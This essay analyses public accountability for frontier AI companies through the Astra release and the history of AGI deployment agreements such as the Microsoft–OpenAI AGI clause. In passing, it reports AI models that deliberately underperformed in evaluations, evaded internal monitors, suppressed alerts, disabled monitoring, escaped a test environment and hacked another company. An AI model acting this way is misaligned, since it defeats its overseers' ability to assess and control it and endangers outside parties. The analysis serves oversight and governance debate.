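# Public accountability of AI companies and independent review of agreements on deploying AGI

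## What is public accountability, and which decisions of AI companies does it concern?

Public accountability means that people who make decisions must explain those decisions to an outside body. That body can question them, reach a judgement and impose consequences, and the public can follow what happens. Scholars developed the idea mainly for ministers, agencies and others who hold public office. It now comes up for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their choices can affect people who never bought anything from them.

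Several of these companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions differ: *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, refers instead to "a wide range of cognitive tasks", and a contract may use its own definition.

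One worry about AGI is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Other experts think this figure is far too high. There are no past cases to check such estimates against, so they rest on guesses about how fast AI will improve, whether very capable systems would pursue aims of their own, and whether methods of control will keep up. People who agree on every published test result can therefore still give very different estimates.

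### Who had to agree to the release of Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

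According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held its largest planned run for longer. This raises the question of who had to be satisfied before the release could go ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The CEO can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Only the company's board can reverse the decision, though a board committee can review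 it. Outsiders may test the model or give an opinion if OpenAI asks them to, but the framework gives them no vote. Laws may add duties beyond those in the framework.

OpenAI also interprets the rules. For a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new, stricter controls and let other work continue. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether that was enough. The answer is debatable, because Astra did not yet have a Critical rating and OpenAI was still working out the stricter requirements.

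By OpenAI's own account, a real risk remained. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that, without such instructions, Astra violated safety restrictions less often than the older model. OpenAI may well have weighed the evidence correctly, but the people a mistake would harm had no part in that judgment.

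### Bovens's definition

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union and had public bodies in mind, but his definition can be applied to companies with little difficulty.

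The actor in the Astra case is OpenAI. Within the company, the actor is harder to identify because the testers, the advisory group, the CEO and the board all contributed to the result. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The framework helps by assigning the final decision to one person.

The case does not meet Bovens's requirement for a forum, which is a specific body, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal, to which the explanation is directed. OpenAI addressed its posts to everyone. It promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but its framework did not require it to wait for their verdict before release. The board committee can act as a forum for the CEO but not for the company, because it is part of the company.

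OpenAI's promise in the framework to publish test results and the reasoning behind major deployments could count as a duty to explain, since Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations. However, OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, and it can rewrite the promise. Anyone could question the company or pass judgement on it, but it could decline to answer, and they would lack the standing to make their judgement count.

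Bovens thinks being held to account differs from merely giving out information because it can lead to a sanction. He defines "sanction" broadly, to include a fine, a veto, a resignation or bad publicity. OpenAI risked bad publicity, but no outside body named in its framework could have blocked the release.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, actors explain themselves after the fact. This suits a minister's spending better than a release that could do its worst damage in the first week. But Bovens also allows for earlier scrutiny, such as a parliamentary committee requiring a minister to justify a position on the eve of a European negotiation, after which the minister may have to change it. Review before a release would work in much the same way. By 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI could already be asked to account for how it had rated the model, tested the safeguards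 and concluded that they sufficed.

### What transparency, consultation and liability leave out

OpenAI was fairly transparent that summer. It published the warning within a day of reaching its conclusion and later disclosed unflattering results. Bovens regards such openness as a prerequisite for accountability, since a forum cannot work without information. But openness falls short of accountability because no one in particular is responsible for examining what is disclosed, and there need not be any consequences if the examination goes badly.

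Consultation gathers other people's views before a decision but leaves the decision-maker free to ignore them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that society must answer how far superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, should exceed human intelligence. It already proposed a measure of capability (perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text) and a criterion for passing the first threshold, but it named no body that could receive society's answer or hold OpenAI to it. Decision-makers can also ignore opinion polls. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, and complains that executives and officials still decide without political accountability.

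Liability is a stronger candidate, because a court can compel answers, reach a verdict and impose a penalty. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. But it usually comes late, and for the very worst outcomes there might be no one left to sue. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California sued four months later, on 16 November, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026); OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.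 Such an order could well prevent later harm, and the prospect of a suit may make a company more careful. But a court needs a legal standard to apply, and here the state relies on general ones, public nuisance and unfair business practice.

### Four ways of examining a company

A forum also needs evidence from sources other than the company it is judging. People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "inspection" as synonyms, although each produces a different kind of knowledge.

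An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations are good at showing that a capability exists. For example, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections in a test and ran commands on the machine, which proved that it could. Evaluations are much worse at showing that a capability is absent. OpenAI's own framework treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities. The evidence for absence is weaker still if the model can underperform on purpose. Tests of behaviour are more informative the more closely they resemble real use. OpenAI built traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell into them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but somewhat less so for Astra's behaviour outside those traps.

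An audit checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. For example, OpenAI says that when its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An auditor could sample these alarms and check how often staff followed the rule. But an auditor who takes the criteria as given would not assess whether 30 minutes is short enough, and so could find full compliance with a bad rule.

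Inspectors visit a company's site to examine its premises, records and equipment. They usually have legal authority to do so and sometimes arrive without notice, which makes it harder for the company to stage what they see. They could find, for example, that a supposedly isolated test machine has a working internet connection. However, they only see conditions on the day of the visit, and they can learn little about how the model will behave by inspecting the building.

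Embedded evaluation places outside reviewers inside the developer for weeks or longer, with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names four organisations that will do this: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task, and talk to the engineers. Such access lets reviewers follow a problem as it develops and notice things nobody thought to ask about. But they depend on the company for that access, and perhaps for being invited back. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, points out that independence means little if the company decides what the public gets to know.

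Specialists widely support outside checking, at least in principle. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, 98% of 51 respondents agreed that AGI developers should commission third-party model audits. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had approached 92 people, and the average response to each of the survey's 50 statements was agreement. Reviewers of all four kinds can find a problem without having the power to stop anything. Bovens observes the same of ombudsmen and audit offices, which are effective mostly because a parliament backs them.

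### The decisions at issue

Releasing a model gets the most attention, but other decisions by AI companies can also put people outside the company at risk or limit later choices. Some of these decisions can be reversed much more fully than others.

- Starting or resuming a training run. The developer can stop a run at any time and lose only money and weeks. It cannot take back what the model does in the meantime, and the Hugging Face attack came out of a test, before any release.
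- Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. This is easy to switch off and hard for outsiders to notice. A model that has been writing the company's code leaves its work behind, however. According to California's complaint, OpenAI found that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It introduced a check that a model must pass before internal use with Astra.
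- Release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, and a narrow release keeps that option more valuable. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a later model with a Critical rating, only to a small group of vetted customers at first, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. Any attack that users have already carried out stays carried out.
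- Declaring that a system is AGI. The company can retract the words. If a contract ties money or rights to them, those may have moved already.
- Transferring model weights or rights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever has a copy can run it. This is the least reversible item here, because nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy. Legal rights can return to the seller, usually at a price and with the buyer's consent.
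- Changing a safety framework. On paper this is fully reversible, and some changes tighten the rules. But a model that went out under a looser version is already in use when the company restores the stricter one. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the risks it covers; it also lets the company lower its safeguards, under conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Google DeepMind (2025) records a change to its own framework in April 2026, which added a new level of capability to track.
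- Signing a contract that settles any of these in advance. One party can rarely undo it alone without paying damages.

### Why a contract can matter as much as a release

The last of those decisions looks like ordinary business, and companies generally treat it that way. It belongs on the list because a contract fixes incentives and control rights before anyone knows what the system will be like.

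If a developer sells a partner the rights to all its models until it reaches AGI, then from the day of signing the developer gains by declaring AGI early and the partner gains by disputing it, whatever the system can do. Microsoft and OpenAI had a roughly similar term, the AGI clause, under which reaching AGI would have changed the two companies' rights. A contract might also require the developer to deliver every new model within thirty days of the end of training. If the safety group finds a serious problem on day twenty, the CEO can still hold the model back, but doing so would break the contract, which makes that decision much harder.

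Early commitment can also work in the public's favour. Before anyone knows who will be ahead, companies may accept limits that the eventual leader would refuse, and it is easy to promise to wait for an outside verdict while the system is still hypothetical. An agreement can therefore commit companies to deploying AGI cautiously or hastily, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the terms.

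An AGI deployment agreement is any contract, charter clause or accord, commercial or not, that settles who may declare that AGI has been achieved, or who may control, use, sell or hold back AGI or systems close to it. A forum that examined only model releases would consider such an agreement too late, because it would be questioning a CEO about a choice that the company's lawyers had mostly made years earlier, before there was a model to test.

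## What have companies agreed about deploying AGI, and what became of those agreements?

Companies began signing agreements on deploying AGI more than a decade ago. The four most relevant here are a contract between DeepMind and Google, a promise in OpenAI's charter, a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and the AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. OpenAI published its charter in full, but most of what outsiders know about the other three comes from company summaries, unnamed sources and a former employee.

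### The DeepMind–Google agreement

Google bought DeepMind, an AI company in London, for $600 million in January 2014. DeepMind had enough cash to stay independent, but its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wanted Google's money and computing power. He also wanted to keep control of what DeepMind built, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating for both. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It placed DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board.

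Buyers rarely accept this, because a parent company can normally tell a subsidiary what to do with its property. The agreement may also be hard to enforce. If Google broke it, DeepMind would be the obvious party to sue, but Google could ordinarily order DeepMind not to. The lawyers may have solved this problem, for example by giving the founders rights of their own, but outsiders can't check because the companies kept the text private.

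Hodson's account of the contract rests on one person familiar with the transaction, who said the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source said all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. The evidence that the board existed is better, because Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, spoke about it publicly. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reports that he described an internal ethics board that dealt with questions about AGI. The company still kept the board's membership secret.

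If the founders did sit on the board, the board could have protected DeepMind from Google, but it would have been much less useful for protecting others from DeepMind, because the founders would have been judging their own work.

DeepMind's health business gives some idea of how well assurances about Google held up. In 2016 Suleyman wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 the business moved under Google's control, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind replied to critics that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not let Google use the data in its other products. Suleyman's assurance was a public statement and the Review Agreement was a contract, so Google may have taken the contract more seriously. But the episode suggests that a parent company can greatly change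 a subsidiary's position by reorganising it, without openly breaking an agreement.

DeepMind's founders also spent years trying to win a more independent legal structure for the company, an effort known as Project Mario. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a 2021 article in The Verge, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the founders suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit because, they argued, no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019 alone. In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over.

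It isn't obvious why the founders needed this if the Review Agreement already gave a panel control of AGI. They may have wanted protection for systems that fell short of AGI, which the agreement as reported would not have covered, or they may have come to doubt that the agreement would hold.

The public also cannot tell whether the agreement still gives an Ethics Board a claim on DeepMind's AGI. The Wall Street Journal's report did not mention the board. It said that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* now describes an internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which the company's chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility chair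 together. So the people who review DeepMind's work today answer to Google.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI publicly promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

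No other company signed this promise, and none can claim anything under it. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and takes safety seriously, and how close the rival is to AGI. The public can read the charter but not the forecasts that OpenAI would use to apply it. OpenAI has never publicly acted on the promise.

The trigger is less precise than it looks because it depends on OpenAI's forecast of a rival's progress. Suppose a rival privately gives itself a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, while OpenAI, knowing less about the rival's work, puts the chance at 40%. OpenAI would then conclude that the promise doesn't apply, and it may never learn that its estimate was too low.

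The promise in OpenAI's charter is also harder to apply when several companies are close together, because it takes effect only if a rival gets near AGI before OpenAI does. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "extremely clear" that AGI would arrive within the next couple of years. If he was right, any rival with models about as good as OpenAI's probably also had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI in that time. But OpenAI could still expect to get there first, and in that case the promise required nothing of it. The promise would apply most clearly to a rival with a long lead, and least clearly in the close race OpenAI was worried about when it wrote the charter.

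OpenAI's later contracts made the promise harder to keep. Assisting a rival would presumably mean sharing models or research methods, and until April 2026 Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which it would struggle to pay for if it stopped competing. The two companies may have agreed on an exception for this case, but the terms they published that month do not include one.

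### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. Unlike the DeepMind agreement and the charter, which concerned a future system, the board covered models that the companies already had and wanted to use, so they could break its rules immediately.

In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but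 did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

Microsoft first denied this through its spokesman, Frank Shaw, who said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 there without the board's approval.

How the rule failed matters for later agreements, even though GPT-4 was far from AGI and a limited test of a search engine was unlikely to cause a disaster. The board got its authority from two companies that both wanted the product to succeed. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main source of money and computing power, so if OpenAI's representatives had objected, they would have been confronting the company that paid for their research. The public found out more than a year later, and only because a former employee was willing to talk. Even then, Microsoft's first answer was wrong, and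 readers had no document to check it against.

The companies did not mention the Deployment Safety Board when they announced new terms in October 2025.

### How the AGI clause began

The AGI clause started as a limit on what OpenAI was selling: Microsoft was paying for pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI kept AGI itself. In 2019 OpenAI needed a great deal of money for computing power. It could have built a product, but it thought this would pull it away from research, so it decided to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this wording from OpenAI's announcement of 22 July 2019 and follows the clause through later versions.

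For some years, OpenAI stated on its website that the board of its nonprofit parent would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that the licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft would then not cover an AGI system.

This had a serious safety argument behind it. An investor that has spent billions of dollars on AI has strong reasons to sell the most powerful system it can get. If the system belongs to a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity, the nonprofit can refuse. OpenAI had also capped its investors' profits. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined an ending in which the board pays the investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit.

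But the clause only kept AGI from Microsoft. As far as the companies have described it, it did not require OpenAI to hold an AGI system back, test it for longer or ask anyone else before using it. It therefore offered protection only if the nonprofit's board was more careful than Microsoft would have been.

It also depended on somebody being able to tell when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a reasonable description of a goal, but two companies could argue for years about whether a system meets it. They would have to agree on whether "most" work means most jobs, tasks or wages, whether physical work counts, and whether a system outperforms humans if it does the work better but needs a person to check it.

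In 2023 the companies reportedly adopted a test that was easier to measure. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The outlet cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors and noted that the companies had not disclosed the agreement itself.

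The figure makes sense as a way of protecting investors. If Microsoft's rights ended only once OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were owed, an early declaration of AGI could not cheat them. But the figure is a very odd test of whether a machine matches human abilities. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that is good at a few popular tasks and hopeless at the rest. Another company might have a system that can do almost any intellectual work but is too dangerous to sell. The reported test was whether systems had the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued that the second system passed. OpenAI and Microsoft would then have been arguing about how much the system could earn, even though nobody should release it.

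Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI kept its charter's definition of AGI alongside the profit test. The definition OpenAI gave the public therefore differed from the one reportedly used in its contract with its largest investor.

### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement as part of a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Under the new terms, summarized in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration.

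Verification would have ended some of Microsoft's rights and left others in place:

- OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and this arrangement would have lasted until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft had access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. This category included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal deployment.
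- Microsoft's intellectual property rights, and Azure's position as the only cloud offering OpenAI's models to software developers, were exclusive until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and they now covered models built after AGI.

The last of these reversed the clause's original purpose, which in 2019 was to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence. From October 2025 the licence would also cover AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase that the summary does not explain. A declaration of AGI could still cost Microsoft money and access to research methods, but it could no longer keep the technology itself from Microsoft. The clause had therefore lost its safety purpose six months before it disappeared.

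Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies described those limits as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but gave no figures.

The public learned very little about the panel. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted a week later that the companies had not named the members, given the criteria or published a definition of AGI. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. It could therefore protect Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it could not protect the public if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to announce it.

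The heads of both companies had already described AGI as a poor thing to measure. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI had written in March that it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That view is sensible, but it makes the October agreement harder to understand, because if capabilities increase gradually, there is no natural date on which a large stream of payments should stop.

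### Who gained from an early or late declaration

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had owed Microsoft $10 billion a year in revenue share, and that the experts could reasonably have disagreed by two years about when it reached AGI. If OpenAI had won the argument for the earlier date, it would have kept up to $20 billion, though the real saving might have been smaller because the October terms also spread the payments over a longer period. OpenAI would also have been free sooner to sell through other cloud companies, and Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's research methods.

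Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, so it would have recovered some of the loss. If OpenAI kept the whole $20 billion and its value rose by the same amount, Microsoft's stake would gain about $5.4 billion, leaving Microsoft about $14.6 billion worse off. Microsoft therefore still had a financial interest in a late date, though a smaller one than if it had owned none of OpenAI.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It depended on Microsoft for computing power and would have been reluctant to start a dispute with it. A claim to have built AGI could also attract regulators, and OpenAI would look foolish if the panel rejected the claim. These reasons could have outweighed the money in a particular year, but neither they nor the money had anything to do with whether the system was safe.

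For example, suppose two AGI systems are equally capable. OpenAI's researchers understand the first well and can reliably stop it. The second sometimes hides what it is doing, and nobody knows how to fix this. OpenAI would save as much by declaring the second to be AGI as by declaring the first, and Microsoft would lose as much. A system that can break into well-defended computer networks but is mediocre at most other work could also do enormous damage without meeting the charter's definition of AGI, and so without triggering the clause.

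Microsoft gained from delaying a declaration of AGI, but not because the delay kept a system off the market. While the companies argued about whether the system was AGI, Microsoft could go on selling it under the existing exclusive terms. An early declaration would not necessarily have stopped sales either. Under the original clause, a worried board could have used one to keep a system away from Microsoft, but OpenAI could then have sold the same system itself and kept more of the proceeds.

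Both companies also had a reason to slant the evidence. OpenAI would want tests that made its models look more general, and Microsoft would want tests that exposed gaps in their abilities. Their dispute might have brought out the truth about capability, as arguments between well-informed opponents sometimes do in court, but neither company would have had a financial reason to look for evidence of danger.

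### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The definition was still not public, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed.

Exactly two months later, on 27 April, the companies announced new terms. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The main changes were these:

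| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030 regardless of progress, up to a total cap |
| Cloud sales of OpenAI's models to developers | Generally only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Through any cloud provider |

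Commercial interests, rather than safety, seem to have prompted the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this could violate their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share, reportedly 20%, of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell elsewhere, Microsoft gained payments that an AGI declaration could not cut short, and both could value what they gained without knowing when AGI would arrive.

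In the published April terms that Willison quotes, the companies did not explicitly say that they had abolished the clause or the panel. He inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and prefaced his conclusion with "as far as I can tell". *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, went further and reported that the panel no longer existed and that OpenAI had no formal duty to announce AGI. The inference is strong because the licence now had a fixed end date and was no longer exclusive, and the payments no longer depended on progress, so a panel would have had little left to decide. Descriptions of the panel as still in force are out of date.

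The change removed both bad incentives. It also removed the only known requirement that outside experts rule on a claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Even a narrow ruling might have been useful to a government or an insurer. But the public probably lost little that it could have relied on, because the companies had not promised to publish the panel's reasoning and the experts would not have been asked whether the system was safe to use.

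### Brockman's remarks of September 2026

The launch of Astra on 3 September showed the practical effect of the change. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's report of the press briefing, where Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

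His answer is the clearest confirmation from OpenAI that the clause had gone. A year earlier, similar words from OpenAI's president could have made people ask whether the company was about to make a declaration that would stop its payments to Microsoft. In September, his words had no contractual consequences.

Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that he did not specify a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. He may have had good reason to change his mind, because Astra was a large advance on several benchmarks. But the charter's definition is about economically valuable work, and Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Even a high score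 on GDPval would not have settled whether Astra met the definition, because it tests single tasks and a job consists of months of them.

In its charter, OpenAI promised to assist another project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. If Brockman is right, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that no rival can now meet that condition. The old clause would have required OpenAI to put a claim as important as having reached AGI to a panel, but under the charter OpenAI can rely on its own belief.

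Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the April terms and the launch, but says this sequence is not evidence of a motive. That seems fair, because the dispute over Amazon's cloud explains the new terms well enough, and OpenAI would have wanted to promote Astra anyway.

### How much of the contracts is public

The wording in this history comes mostly from company announcements, but only the contracts would show what the companies were bound to do. OpenAI's October 2025 summary gives the dates on which Microsoft's rights would end, but it leaves out how the companies would choose the panel, how long the panel could take and what would happen if one side rejected its verdict. The $100 billion threshold has weaker support, since it comes from a press report about documents for investors. The account of DeepMind's Review Agreement is weaker still, because it depends on an unnamed source.

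Some of the text may still become public. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The company must eventually make the S-1 public if it goes ahead with the sale. US rules generally require a newly listed company to attach its important contracts, which can include contracts signed in the previous two years that have since been replaced. The October 2025 agreement could fall within that period. However, the company may redact passages that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. OpenAI could argue that the old definition of AGI met those conditions once the payments no longer depended on AGI.

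## Why should people outside the companies have a say?

Companies normally decide for themselves what contracts to sign with each other and when to release a product, so anyone who wants outsiders to have a say in these decisions has to explain why AGI is different. The five main arguments concern imposed risk, conflicts of interest, honest mistakes, legitimacy and power. Some support letting outside experts examine the evidence, while others support letting the public or its representatives make the decision, which is a much bigger demand.

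### The company gets the gain and everyone shares the risk

The argument from imposed risk goes like this:

- Releasing a very capable AI system can endanger people who never agreed to it.
- The company that releases the system gets a large part of the gain, but it would bear only a tiny part of the loss if things went badly.
- A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore take risks that are far too large for everyone else.
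- So somebody who speaks for everyone else should take part in the decision.

An invented example shows how far a company's stake can differ from the public's. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $100 billion by releasing a system early, and the early release adds 1% to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The catastrophe would wipe out the company, so its expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. That leaves the company with an expected net gain of about $90 billion. If the lives of the world's 8 billion people are valued at $1 million each, they total $8,000 trillion. The expected loss of life is 1% of that, or $80 trillion, which is 800 times the company's $100 billion gain.

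The company would profit from an early release at any added risk below about 9%. If the company's $100 billion gain were the only benefit, the release would be worthwhile for humanity as a whole only at an added risk below 1 in 80,000. The company's managers and shareholders would presumably also care about their own deaths in the catastrophe, but at $1 million a life, counting even 100,000 of them would add only $1 billion to the expected loss.

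The example's value of $1 million a life is low for a rich country. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a typical American value ten times as high, at which avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. The example also leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without considering the distant future.

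The usual remedy for this kind of gap is liability. If a factory has to pay for the damage from its smoke, its owners will count that damage when they decide how much to produce. Ordinary liability can work well where a company can afford the harm. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for a cyberattack that cost $50 billion, and would be more careful if it had to. But a company can't lose more than it has. The catastrophe in the example already destroys the whole $1 trillion, so making the company liable for every death would leave its expected loss at $10 billion. Compulsory insurance has the same problem, because no insurer could pay out $8,000 trillion. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asked the US Senate to clarify who is liable for harm from AI, but she wanted this in addition to independent audits (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024).

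### Delay can cost lives too

The example counts only the company's gain, and the rest of the world might gain far more. The early release would have to be worth $80 trillion, or $10,000 for every person alive, to reverse the result. Getting a slightly better chatbot three months early is not worth that much, though getting a system that could cure most diseases might be.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a case for speed based on the life expectancy of people alive today, although his earlier work did much to draw attention to existential risk from AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on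 average. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

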